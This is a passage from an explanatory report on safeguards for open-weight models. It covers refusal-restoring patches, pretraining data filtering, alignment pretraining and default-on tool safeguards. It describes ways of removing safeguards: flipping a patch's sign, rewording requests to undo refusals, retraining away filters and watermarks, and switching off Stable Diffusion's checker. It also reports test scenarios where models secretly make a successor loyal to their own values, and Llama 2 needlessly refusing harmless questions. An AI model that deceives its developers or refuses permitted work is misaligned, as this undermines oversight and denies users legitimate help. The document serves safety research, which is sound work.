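GradShield is the only remedy that works well in all three cases, though its inventors designed the comparison. Safe LoRA barely helped in any of them. But a careless developer is unlikely to have a dataset in which one example in eleven is openly harmful. The milder conversations are probably closer to what ends up in an unread dataset, and the safety examples worked best against those. They also worked well against examples that teach obedience, which are easy to write by accident when building a cooperative assistant.

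None of the three mixtures is completely harmless, so the comparison doesn't directly show which remedy is best after ordinary fine-tuning. A model that has lost three points of safety may need very little repair, and a remedy that makes it noticeably more reluctant could do more harm than good.

### A ready-made patch

Someone who downloads another person's derivative can't change how its maker trained it. Seth and colleagues describe methods that edit the finished weights in seconds, using only the damaged model and copies of the models it came from. The person applying Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter doesn't even have to work anything out, because one team prepares a small file for each model family, and anyone can attach it to any derivative of that family.

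To prepare the file, the team runs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the official instruct model. For each layer, it records the model's internal activity just after the model has read each request, then averages that activity over each set. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a direction, v. This took one or two minutes for the small models on a single older graphics processor.

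The patch then changes certain weight matrices in each layer. If W is the original matrix, the new one is

W + λ × v(vᵀW)

where v has length 1 and λ sets the strength of the patch. For the small models λ was 0.2, so the part of the layer's output that lies along v becomes 20% larger and the rest stays the same. The user loads this change with the model and can remove it later. No further training is necessary. The idea is that a derivative which still partly distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones will respond to the difference more strongly.

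There is some reason to expect this to work on many derivatives. Han and Takahashi found that fine-tuning had moved the small models' weights mostly at right angles to the direction that governs refusals. This counts somewhat against the theory that a new task overwrites refusals, and it suggests that the original direction may still be useful after fine-tuning.

On the eight Llama models, the patch raised average safety by 8.5 points, from 50.9 to 59.3, compared with 55.8 for the official Instruct model. Refusal to help with hacking rose by 2.9 points. The patched models answered 27.9% of harmless requests, down from 30.0%. These rates are low because the test requests sound alarming, and even the official model answered only 27.4% of them. Measured general ability did not change, but the official model scored only 16.9 out of 100 on that test, so scores had little room to fall.

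The patch's side effects were worse in larger models. It raised the safety of the Llama-3.1-8B derivatives by only 1.3 points and lowered the share of harmless requests they answered by 4.4 points. For the Qwen3.5-27B derivatives, safety rose by 5.6 points and the share of harmless requests answered fell by 7.6 points. An earlier version of the technique, which uses one direction for the whole network at full strength, left the small Qwen derivatives answering fewer than 5% of harmless requests, so a developer with customers would quickly remove it.

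On the same eight Llama models, another patch, RESTA, raised safety by 5.9 points and also made the models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. SafetyLock raised safety by 5.8 points but nearly halved the share of harmless requests that the models answered. Han and Takahashi found that their own patch caused fewer refusals of harmless requests when they took the harmless examples from Alpaca instead of from safety tests. For one Qwen derivative, this turned a 4.2-point fall in answers to harmless requests into a 4.5-point rise, but the gain in safety shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6.

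Averages also hide failures. When Han and Takahashi averaged each model's four scores, three of the eight Llama models did worse with the patch. None of their measurements of a model's weights before patching predicted which models would benefit, so a developer has to test the patched model to find out.

The 8.5-point gain depends on how refusals are counted. Han and Takahashi used three language models as judges and took the majority view, but the judges agreed unanimously on only 22% of responses. If one judge's vote is enough to count a response as a refusal, the gain rises to 26.6 points. If a program looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot", the gain is 1.2 points. In one case the label changed from compliance to refusal although the two responses began with almost the same words. The patch probably makes the Llama models safer, since all three methods show a gain, but the size of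 the gain is very uncertain. The test requests also came from the same collections as those used to build the patch, and nobody tested the patched models against jailbreaks designed for them.

Latif and colleagues offer a slower repair for reasoning models. Their method makes small random changes to the weights, has another model grade the results, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored best. It reduced VibeThinker-3B's unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%, slightly below the rate for the Qwen model that VibeThinker came from, and accuracy on a mathematics test fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%. The training set had only 15 harmful requests and 15 harmless ones, but the run took far more than a single step and produced 90,000 responses for Anthropic's Claude Opus to grade. Claude also graded the final test, and Latif and colleagues did only one run.

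### Which remedy a careless developer would use

Mixing in a published set of safety examples is the most plausible choice for someone who does their own fine-tuning. A hurried developer could add the file in a few minutes, and would not have to remember it if the training tool included it automatically. The publisher could check for excessive refusals once for each popular model, which would be more reliable than asking thousands of users to do it.

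A patch suits people who use derivatives that others have made. It needs no training data and little skill, and a company that hosts models could attach it for its customers. There is currently no public library of these patches. Han and Takahashi plan to publish their code if the paper is accepted, but to release the patches only in stages, because anyone who reverses the sign of a patch can use it to weaken refusals. They accept that people may attach a patch without testing the result for low-stakes uses, but they want tests before and after for anything more serious.

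An even easier remedy is to give the model standing instructions to refuse harmful requests, which takes one paragraph of text and no training. Latif and colleagues describe earlier work that recommends leaving such instructions out during fine-tuning and adding them when the model is in use. The instructions protect only the developer's own product, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out.

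GradShield is too much work for a small team with no safety test, and Hu and colleagues intend it mainly for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. Such a company can spread the work over many customers and refuse to release a model that fails. OpenAI seems to have done something similar. In 2023, Qi and colleagues made GPT-3.5 Turbo more harmful by fine-tuning it on Alpaca through OpenAI's service. Two years later, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly, and it became less harmful. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards to the service, and a safety evaluation appeared in the service's records. This is the best example here of a remedy that works for careless people, because the customer didn't have to do anything.

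The same service made careful testing harder. OpenAI flagged the researchers' account for "Political Campaigning", almost certainly because SORRY-Bench includes requests for political persuasion. The researchers had to drop ten questions to finish the test, and a small company might have given up instead.

None of these remedies will help much if the developer dislikes refusals. That developer can leave out the safety examples, detach the patch and delete the standing instructions without any special skill. The only protection left is then whatever the original developer built into the weights before release, or a host that requires a test.

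### What refusal scores miss

Most of these studies measure safety by counting how often a model refuses. That count can go wrong in both directions.

A model can fail to refuse and still do no harm. Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use against a relative at dinner. The Mistral model wrote a string of abuse, while the Llama model produced a vague remark about the economy. SORRY-Bench counted both as fulfilling the request. Similarly, a model with a billion parameters may comply with a request for help with a cyberattack but write code that doesn't work. Compliance would matter much more in a model that could write working code, yet most of the evidence on fine-tuning comes from small models, because they take little compute to train and test.

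A good score also doesn't always mean that the model refused. VibeThinker-3B often ran on without reaching an answer, and on one test it finished only 64% of its responses. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered its rate of unsafe answers from 18.3% to 11.7%. Reasoning models can also write out harmful instructions while thinking and then decline in the final answer. Companies that keep their models on their own servers usually hide the reasoning, but anyone running an open-weight model can read it.

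Small changes in wording can also undo a refusal. Latif and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in 20 styles and found that the most effective style raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's compliance rate from 13% to 92%. A gain of a few points on the original wording may therefore give almost no protection against a user who tries several phrasings. A model that refuses malicious questions may still attempt practical hacking tasks, as GLM-5.2 did.

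Developers sometimes want a model to lose certain refusals. The test that Taraghi and colleagues used counts personalised financial advice as a harm, because Meta's and OpenAI's policies restricted it. If a bank successfully fine-tunes a model to give such advice under supervision, the model's safety score will fall. The bank needs to know whether the advice is sound and whether the model has also become more willing to help with fraud. Taraghi and colleagues recommend checking the score for each category separately, which would show whether help with fraud had increased. In their study, fraud was one of four categories in which safety fell significantly, although the overall change was too small to distinguish from chance.

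A small developer could learn more from a short comparison than from a single refusal score on a large test. It could send the model the same harmful and harmless requests before and after fine-tuning, several times each, using the settings and instructions planned for the product, and have someone read the answers that changed. A hundred requests would be too few to detect a loss of three points, but they would probably reveal one as large as Sushi-Coder's. They would also show immediately if the team had downloaded the untuned base model by mistake.

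## Which safeguards can be built in before a model is released?

A safety method meant for people who fine-tune models works only if thousands of them hear of it, adopt it, run it correctly and keep using it. If the original developer builds a safeguard into the weights before release, only that developer has to find the method and apply it correctly. Everyone who later downloads the model gets the protection, including people who have never thought about safety.

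A built-in safeguard still works only if later users leave it intact, and even harmless fine-tuning can damage it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a Llama 3.1 model that the researchers had safety-trained themselves. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from zero to 67% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

The original developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss had needed a similar fix, OpenAI could have published a repaired version, but as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, a repair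 works only where downstream developers choose to install it.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

If a model never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, fine-tuning it on customer-service chats won't teach it how. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They trained some on ordinary web text and scientific papers, and others on the same material with documents related to biological threats removed.

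The filter has two stages. A simple program first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model picked out of relevant scientific papers. About 92% of the pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking, so they stay in the training data. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain the unwanted knowledge.

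O'Brien and colleagues removed any document that the classifier rated above about 1%. In the last part of the training data, which contained more science, this removed 5% of the documents. They also trained a version with a 50% cut-off, which removed only 2%. A hurried developer could easily choose 50% because it looks like the natural setting.

The team's strictest filter used no classifier and removed every document that the word search flagged. In one test, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The model trained on the filtered data scored 24% on a test of biothreat knowledge, about the same as guessing, while the unfiltered model scored 36%. On a multiple-choice version of the test, it scored 35%, compared with 43% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing, so it had probably kept some knowledge or learned to spot likely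 answers. Its average on four tests of general ability was only half a point lower than the unfiltered model's.

Using both stages throughout gave almost the same reduction in dangerous knowledge and slightly better general ability. A small team could therefore skip the classifier if it didn't mind losing a lot of harmless biology, though that loss would matter to a company training a model for biology students.

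Building and running both stages of the filter took 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training the model. But the filtering run occupied 80 specialised chips for about a day and a half, or roughly 18% of the chip-hours in one training run. A developer that rents chips by the hour would care more about the chip-hours, although it could run the word search on ordinary processors and reuse the filtered data for other models.

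Filtering held up very well against accidental removal. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on Wikipedia articles, the models' knowledge of biothreats did not change. The same harmless training quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biothreats, more than ten times as much as the methods applied after pretraining could withstand.

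A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone else supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the passage containing each answer. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore be able to find and use information it wasn't trained on. This matters less than it seems, because a person with the same search tool could also find the passage, though they might not understand it. The team also added false information about biothreats to the training data, hoping to confuse anyone who tried to restore the knowledge. This didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the tests.

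### Half a filter

OpenAI had much less success with gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company reused a GPT-4o filter for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. The paper compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut this way. With refusals trained out of both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

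The most likely explanation is that halving a dataset removes few facts, because most of them also appear in the remaining half. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to remove every relevant document. Their comparison also better isolated the effect of filtering, because their models differed only in the filtering, while gpt-oss and o4-mini differed in many other ways.

Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. According to Casper and colleagues, it has worked for whole areas of science but not for narrow topics within them. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking skills, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. This gap is serious because the hacking skills of open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 already cause concern.

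There is some evidence that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins than the unfiltered models did, and the gap grew with model size, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering hardly changed performance on other proteins.

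A developer can also use the removed documents in training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained language models of up to about 1 billion parameters on web text after removing the most medical fifth, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting the removed documents. The largest model then needed about 20 times as much further training to match an unfiltered model on medical papers as it did after filtering alone. The smallest model needed only three times as much.

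Even the larger figure was only about 2 million tokens, or perhaps 1.6 million words, of medical text. The method also adds a setting the developer can get wrong, because suppressing medical knowledge too strongly damages the model's other abilities.

### Teaching good behaviour during pretraining

Filtering has much less effect on a model's dispositions, such as its tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different data mixtures. They then gave each model ordinary safety training and afterwards fine-tuned it on school maths problems. The table shows how many harmful requests succeeded after this fine-tuning.

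| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus careful rewrites of mildly harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus conversations that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus explanations of why such requests are wrong | 20.0% |

Removing all the harmful text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. O'Brien and colleagues tested a filtered model from the same project and found it only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than an unfiltered one, and easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. They suggest that a filter can keep out dangerous scientific knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents. A model does not need specialized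 knowledge, however, to be abusive or go along with a bad request.

Before the maths fine-tuning, all of Maini and colleagues' models complied with almost no harmful requests. An ordinary safety test at that point would have shown no difference between them, and a developer could have concluded that the extra work on pretraining was wasted. The difference appeared only after the fine-tuning, which is the kind of harmless change a downstream developer might make.

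Maini and colleagues reduced the figure further, to about 8%, by marking harmful passages in the pretraining data with a warning tag. They also designed a way of generating text that avoids whatever the model associates with the tag. This method runs when someone uses the model, so a careless developer could easily leave it out and might get less protection. Maini and colleagues mention a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests, but they found no increase when they tested 300 such requests.

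Including refusals in pretraining may make a model's safety last longer. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites research suggesting that fine-tuned models tend to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining. If so, a model whose pretraining included refusals would tend to drift back towards safer behaviour.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) applied the same idea to models that might act against their developers' wishes. Web text contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model may learn from it how an AI is expected to behave. The team generated millions of documents, including news articles, stories and textbook chapters, in which an AI faces a temptation and behaves well. These made up about 1% of the training data for a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

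They tested the model on thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to its own values. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. Filtering out writing about AI reduced the figure only to 31%. The team had written the extra documents to match these scenarios, but the rate fell by about as much, from 40% to 6%, on a separate set of scenarios that had no matching documents.

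The effect lasted through later safety training and harmless fine-tuning. After identical safety training, and with instructions to behave well, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time and the other model 9%. But the effect did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Picking between two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task, and models of this size can't do long tasks. The result is therefore promising as protection against accidental damage to a model's dispositions, but it is little evidence about the most capable systems.

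### Rehearsing the damage

Developers can also harden a model against harmful fine-tuning during safety training, which follows pretraining. Two methods, Vaccine and Booster, do this by simulating the effects of such fine-tuning. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Marican and colleagues, 2026) explains both methods and combines them.

Ordinary safety training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's replies to harmful requests are from the safe replies in the training data. Later fine-tuning can shift the model's internal activity and so disturb those replies. Vaccine shifts the activity on purpose during safety training. At each step it finds the small shift that would do the most harm:

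shifted activity = h + ρ × g / ‖g‖

Here h is the original activity, g is the direction in which a change to h raises the loss fastest, and ρ sets the size of the shift. Vaccine then minimises the loss with the shift in place, so the model learns to give the safe reply despite it.

Booster works on the weights instead. It takes a small trial step of harmful training, measures how much the step has helped the model to produce harmful answers, and restores the original weights. It then minimises

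safety loss + λ × (harmful loss before the trial step − harmful loss after it)

where λ sets how much the second part counts. If the trial step barely reduces the harmful loss, real harmful training should make slow progress too.

Akram and colleagues applied the methods to Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned the resulting models on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples. The combined method produced the least harmful text, according to OpenAI's automatic moderation score. Booster on its own preserved the most refusals, five out of ten. But with only ten prompts and one run per version, a single different answer would have changed the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Akram and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe the trade-off as an observed pattern, not an established effect.

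The combined method needs about four times as much computation per step as ordinary safety training. The original developer does this extra computation once, and people who fine-tune the model later don't have to change anything. The method would therefore suit careless users if larger tests confirm that it works. They may not, because outside testers have usually found methods of this kind much weaker than their inventors reported.

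Another approach is to reward good behaviour across a wide range of situations. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that a model trained this way was harder to push into harmful behaviour, through either prompts or harmful fine-tuning, than a comparison model trained with the same amount of computation.

### Accident and deliberate removal

Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. A safeguard can still be useful, just as a child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle prevents poisonings even though adults can open it.

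A developer can test whether a safeguard resists accidental removal by fine-tuning the model on the kinds of harmless data that customers use and repeating the safety tests. The safeguard should survive nearly every time, because customers who fine-tune the model won't be checking whether it still works. To resist deliberate removal, the safeguard has to make removal more expensive than the remover can afford, or more trouble than getting the same help elsewhere.

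Data filtering is excellent by the standard for accidents but much less impressive by the standard for deliberate removal. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing, and they restored the lost abilities of their own largest protein model for about $80. Both figures assume that the person already has suitable data and knows how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle. The collection of papers and test questions they used cost its creators more than $200,000, and it covers only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Nobody seems to have measured how good the data would have to be to reverse the filtering.

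Refusals don't create this obstacle, because a model that refuses to share knowledge still contains it. A developer worried about both kinds of user should therefore filter out the most dangerous knowledge and use the other methods to keep the model's general behaviour steady.

Suppose people make 1,000 derivatives of a model, 990 for ordinary purposes and 10 to remove its refusals. A safeguard that survives all harmless fine-tuning but no deliberate attack still works in 99% of the derivatives. If harm comes mainly from ordinary products giving users bad answers, the safeguard prevents most of the harm it was designed to prevent. It prevents very little if the harm comes from criminals looking for a model that will help them, because they can all use the same copy without refusals from a public website.

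Developers should therefore report the two results separately, but most currently report neither. Casper and colleagues examined the documents of ten popular open-weight model families, and only gpt-oss had a published test of what the model could do after someone had tampered with it. That test covered deliberate misuse, so a hospital programmer can't use it to predict how fine-tuning on clinical notes will affect the model's refusals.

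### Who pays

All these methods have drawbacks for the original developer, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Tice and colleagues' extra documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four points, which a company competing on benchmarks would notice. Filtering reduces performance less, but it also removes harmless documents, and customers who work on vaccines may want the very knowledge it removes. Casper and colleagues say that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models. A company that publishes its weights for free can't easily charge for making them safer.

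Some methods would reduce the commercial loss. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network during training. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep the full version for trusted customers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could train a filtered model and give trusted customers access to a separate database of sensitive information. This relies on the model's ability to use what it reads, which is a weakness when the weights are public.

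So far, research groups and governments have paid for much of the work. *Deep Ignorance* was a joint project of the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, with pretraining runs covered by a $476,000 computing contract. A small lab could not repeat that research, but it doesn't have to, because the team published its code and models. Maini and colleagues released 100 billion tokens of rewritten web text, along with refusals and moral explanations, and Tice and colleagues released their documents about well-behaved AI. Other developers can add this material to their training data without paying to generate it.

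### When the original developer is careless

Relying on upstream developers for safeguards also means that one careless developer can leave thousands of derivatives unprotected. Fast followers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai are now upstream developers, since many people build on their models. Of the ten reports in Casper and colleagues' review, four did not mention choosing training data for safety, including those for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. The other six did, some in no more than three sentences, and a few of those described later safety training rather than the filtering of pretraining data. A company may do more than it reports, but a downstream developer cannot tell.

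Because there are so few upstream developers, a government or a large customer that wanted better safeguards could put pressure on the makers of ten model families much more easily than on everyone who fine-tunes them. It could also test the finished models, including whether their refusals survive harmless fine-tuning.

Someone else can sometimes repair a careless developer's model. Tice and colleagues found that their documents worked nearly as well when added only at the end, in an extra stage that was less than 1% the size of the original training. After safety training, the model given the documents at the end chose the bad action 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model that had seen such documents throughout. A university or nonprofit could therefore take a published base model, train it a little further and release a better-behaved version, although careless developers would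 still have to choose that version over the original.

A developer who skips data filtering cannot easily make up for it later, because the model has already learned what the filter should have kept out. Methods for removing knowledge after training lose their effect most easily.

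## Do default-on safeguards spread through open-source tools and stay on?

A safeguard in a model's weights depends on the company that trained the model, and some of those companies are careless too. Developers also depend on the people who write the software for loading, fine-tuning and running models. If those people make a safeguard default-on, it is active unless a developer switches it off, so someone in a hurry gets it without deciding anything.

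Default-on safeguards are meant to reach many more developers than optional ones would, stay on, and still work when those developers use them. Each of these can fail separately. A filter might reach every developer but be so annoying that they switch it off, or it might stay on for years without catching much.

### A file format that became the standard

The clearest success is a safer file format for sharing models, which doesn't affect how they behave. For years, developers usually saved models in pickle, Python's own format for storing almost any kind of object. A pickle file contains instructions that the computer carries out while loading it, so an attacker can hide a command in a model and have it run on the computer of anyone who opens the file. In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and a short description of them.

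EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* describes how Hugging Face changed the default to safetensors in stages. An outside audit found no critical flaw that would let a file run an attacker's code. Safetensors files also loaded faster, by a factor of about 100 on an ordinary processor. After the audit, Hugging Face arranged for Transformers, its library for running models, to install safetensors automatically. It planned to wait some months before saving new models in the format, so that enough users would have software that could read them. Transformers made the switch in version 4.35.0, according to the release notes reproduced in *pypi transformers 4.35.0*.

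Before the switch, developers had to choose the format, and few did so unprompted. Casey, Damian and colleagues tracked 1,032 Hugging Face repositories (pages that hold a model's files) in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025). All were older than safetensors and still active in 2024. They found 418 updates that added safetensors files, and in 95.7% of these, the owner had accepted a converted file from Hugging Face's automatic tool. Anyone could run the tool on any public model, and the owner only had to approve the result.

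Across Hugging Face, owners had accepted only 13.9% of the tool's offers to convert their models and 83.5% were still unanswered, although the company's own staff accepted 93% of theirs. Some owners worried that the converted model would behave differently, and a few had received files that crashed or wouldn't load. Others may never have noticed the offer. Acceptance rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024, but a one-click option is still much weaker than a default.

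Only about 18 of the 418 updates came from owners who had not used the tool. Most of those 18 came after November 2023, when Transformers changed its default. This timing is consistent with the new default having caused them, but 18 updates are too few to prove it.

Later counts cover many more models. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate for 2023. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted formats in popular repositories of any age, and *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked only at popular repositories less than a year old. In both, "popular" means about 1,000 or more downloads a month.

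| Period | What the figure covers | Share with pickle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Open models in general | 80% | *PickleFuzzer* |
| March 2025 | Popular repositories of any age | 44.9% | Kellas and colleagues |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Popular repositories created in that year | 9.3% | Qin and colleagues |

These figures don't form a single trend, because the 2025 count includes old repositories and the last one does not. Owners seldom delete old files, and 98.7% of the repositories that Casey and colleagues saw adopt safetensors kept theirs. The last row is the best guide to what developers do now, and about nine in ten of the new repositories contained no pickle file. Safetensors explains only part of this, since GGUF, another safe format, has become common for running language models on personal computers. The remaining pickle files don't all come from small or careless developers.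 The most popular one that Qin and colleagues found belonged to OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Downloads of repositories that offer only pickle files, at more than 400 million a month, are a better measure of the danger than downloads of all repositories containing pickle files. The total rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion a month over the two years to March 2025, but about 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors. Transformers picks the safer file when it finds both, so many of the people behind those downloads probably never opened a pickle file.

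The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* now calls the format a de facto standard, but not everyone adopted it for safety. Casey and colleagues quote one developer telling another that faster loading mattered more than the precaution. A careless developer could easily choose the format for speed too and still be protected.

### When the safe setting breaks something

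The maintainers of PyTorch, the framework most developers use to build models, tried to make pickle itself safer. In 2022 they added an optional loading mode that rejects any file that calls functions outside a short approved list, and about two years later they made it the default. Their notice to developers, *BC-Breaking Change*, explains that plain files of weights should load as before but that some other files will now fail. For some of those, it recommends switching the protection off, which takes one setting.

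Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model would not load in PyTorch's safe mode. Together these 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month, so the makers of other software had a strong reason to work around the problem. The maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, turned the safe mode off in their own code so that flair's models would keep working. One of those models has had more than a million downloads. Everyone who loads it through flair loses PyTorch's protection without changing a setting, and probably without knowing that the protection existed.

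A default can therefore disappear the same way it spreads, when one maintainer changes a line and thousands of people inherit the change without thinking about it.

Those users still have the warnings that Hugging Face displays after scanning pickle files. The scanner marks the popular flair model as suspicious, although Kellas and colleagues checked its code and found it harmless. In tests by Qin and colleagues, the same scanner wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. They also collected Hugging Face's verdicts on 8,859 pickle files, of which 21 were "unsafe" and 2,998 were "caution". Developers will probably stop reading the cautions if they appear on about a third of files.

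### An image filter with an off switch

Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, is a closer test because its safeguard limits what the model produces. Developers could run it through diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, which turned on a safety checker by default. The checker examines each finished picture and replaces suspect ones with a black rectangle. Everyone who used the standard setup got the checker, including people who had never heard of it.

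It was harder to find out how well the checker worked. Its documentation was so poor that Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) had to reverse-engineer the checker in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. They found that it screened for sexual content but not for violence or gore. A school that built a drawing tool on Stable Diffusion and left the checker on would reasonably have assumed that it covered violence and gore too.

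Many people learned how to switch the safety checker off. Version 0.5.1 of diffusers made this simpler, and a post in *Lesson 9 official topic*, a discussion page for an online machine-learning course, gave the line of code but asked readers not to use it in anything facing the public. Packt's *Turning off the model safety checker*, a section of a programming textbook, gives similar code and explains that false alarms can produce a completely black image. It suggests switching the checker off temporarily, while testing. This is sensible, but the developer has to remember to turn the checker back on before release, and nothing in the product will show that it is missing.

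These pages show that the instructions were easy to find and that false alarms were a common reason for wanting them, but not how many developers followed them or how many forgot to switch the checker back on.

The default also did not carry over to version 2 of the model. In the forum thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, a user wanted the checker but couldn't work out how to get it, and someone replied with code to paste in. Another participant had found that the checker still worked on a fine-tuned model. Version 2 had even lost the warning about the checker, after patrickvonplaten (2022) changed the model's settings in *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker*. Stability AI had filtered sexual images out of version 2's training data, so this was not simple neglect. But a developer who moved to version 2 expecting it to come with the checker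 would have been wrong.

A company that hosts models can keep a safeguard on by default more reliably. Replicate's *Safety checking* says that the company turns on a checker when people use the image generators SDXL and Flux through its website. The checker also runs on every fine-tuned version of either model, without any work by the makers of those versions. This default protects casual visitors and people running small experiments. Developers who call the models from their own software, including those with the most users, can switch the checker off, for instance to use their own filter.

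### Prompts that made models refuse too much

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's first message. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 with a default system prompt that told it to be helpful, respectful and safe. Users complained that the model refused harmless questions, and Meta soon recommended removing the prompt as the default. It kept the text as an example for users who wanted to experiment. The Transformers library had its own setting for the Llama prompt, which was on by default in earlier versions and off in later ones.

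Mistral, a French AI company, made its safety prompt optional from the start. The four-sentence prompt asks the model to avoid harmful, unethical or prejudiced content. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in a test with the prompt on. The paper doesn't report how many the model declined with the prompt off, so the result doesn't show how much the prompt helped.

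Mistral measured how much a safety prompt lowered its model's performance. On MT-Bench, which scores the quality of a chatbot's answers out of 10, Mistral 7B scored 6.84 with no prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's prompt and 6.38 with Llama 2's. The 0.26-point drop with Mistral's own prompt was enough to put the model below Meta's larger Llama 2 13B, which had scored 6.65. A young company trying to attract users had an obvious reason to leave the prompt off by default.

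Jiang and colleagues also asked both models how to kill a Linux process, that is, stop a program. With the safety prompts on, Mistral's model explained the command, while Llama 2 refused on the grounds that harming processes was unethical. Both answered correctly with the prompts off. Anyone running Llama 2 for programmers would have found this failure within days. Deleting the prompt would have fixed it, but would also have removed whatever protection the prompt gave against real dangers.

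Meta has since reversed its approach. Its documentation for Llama 4, copied in *Suggested System Prompt*, offers a prompt meant to reduce needless refusals and "preachy" language. According to Mistral's *Safe Prompt*, the company has deprecated its safety prompt and recommends a separate filter instead.

### Watermarks inside and outside the model

A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets software recognise an image as AI-generated. Stable Diffusion's original code added one in a separate step, after the model had made the picture, and deleting a single line removed it. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, moved the watermark into the model's decoder, the part that produces the final image. They briefly fine-tuned the decoder so that every picture would carry a chosen string of bits, which a separate program could read. The program still recognised over 90%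 of pictures cropped to a tenth of their content, with fewer than one false alarm in a million.

With this design, a careless developer can't lose the watermark by deleting a line of code or forgetting a step. People who fine-tune Stable Diffusion to draw in a new style usually leave the decoder alone, so the watermark would probably survive that too. It doesn't survive a deliberate attack, though. In *Stable Signature is Unstable*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) removed it by fine-tuning the model further, and the pictures looked as good as before.

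For language models, Casper and colleagues make the same distinction between watermarks in the weights and watermarks that depend on a special way of choosing words, which users can switch off. Google's SynthID is the second kind. The Transformers library supports it, but it is off unless the developer sets it up.

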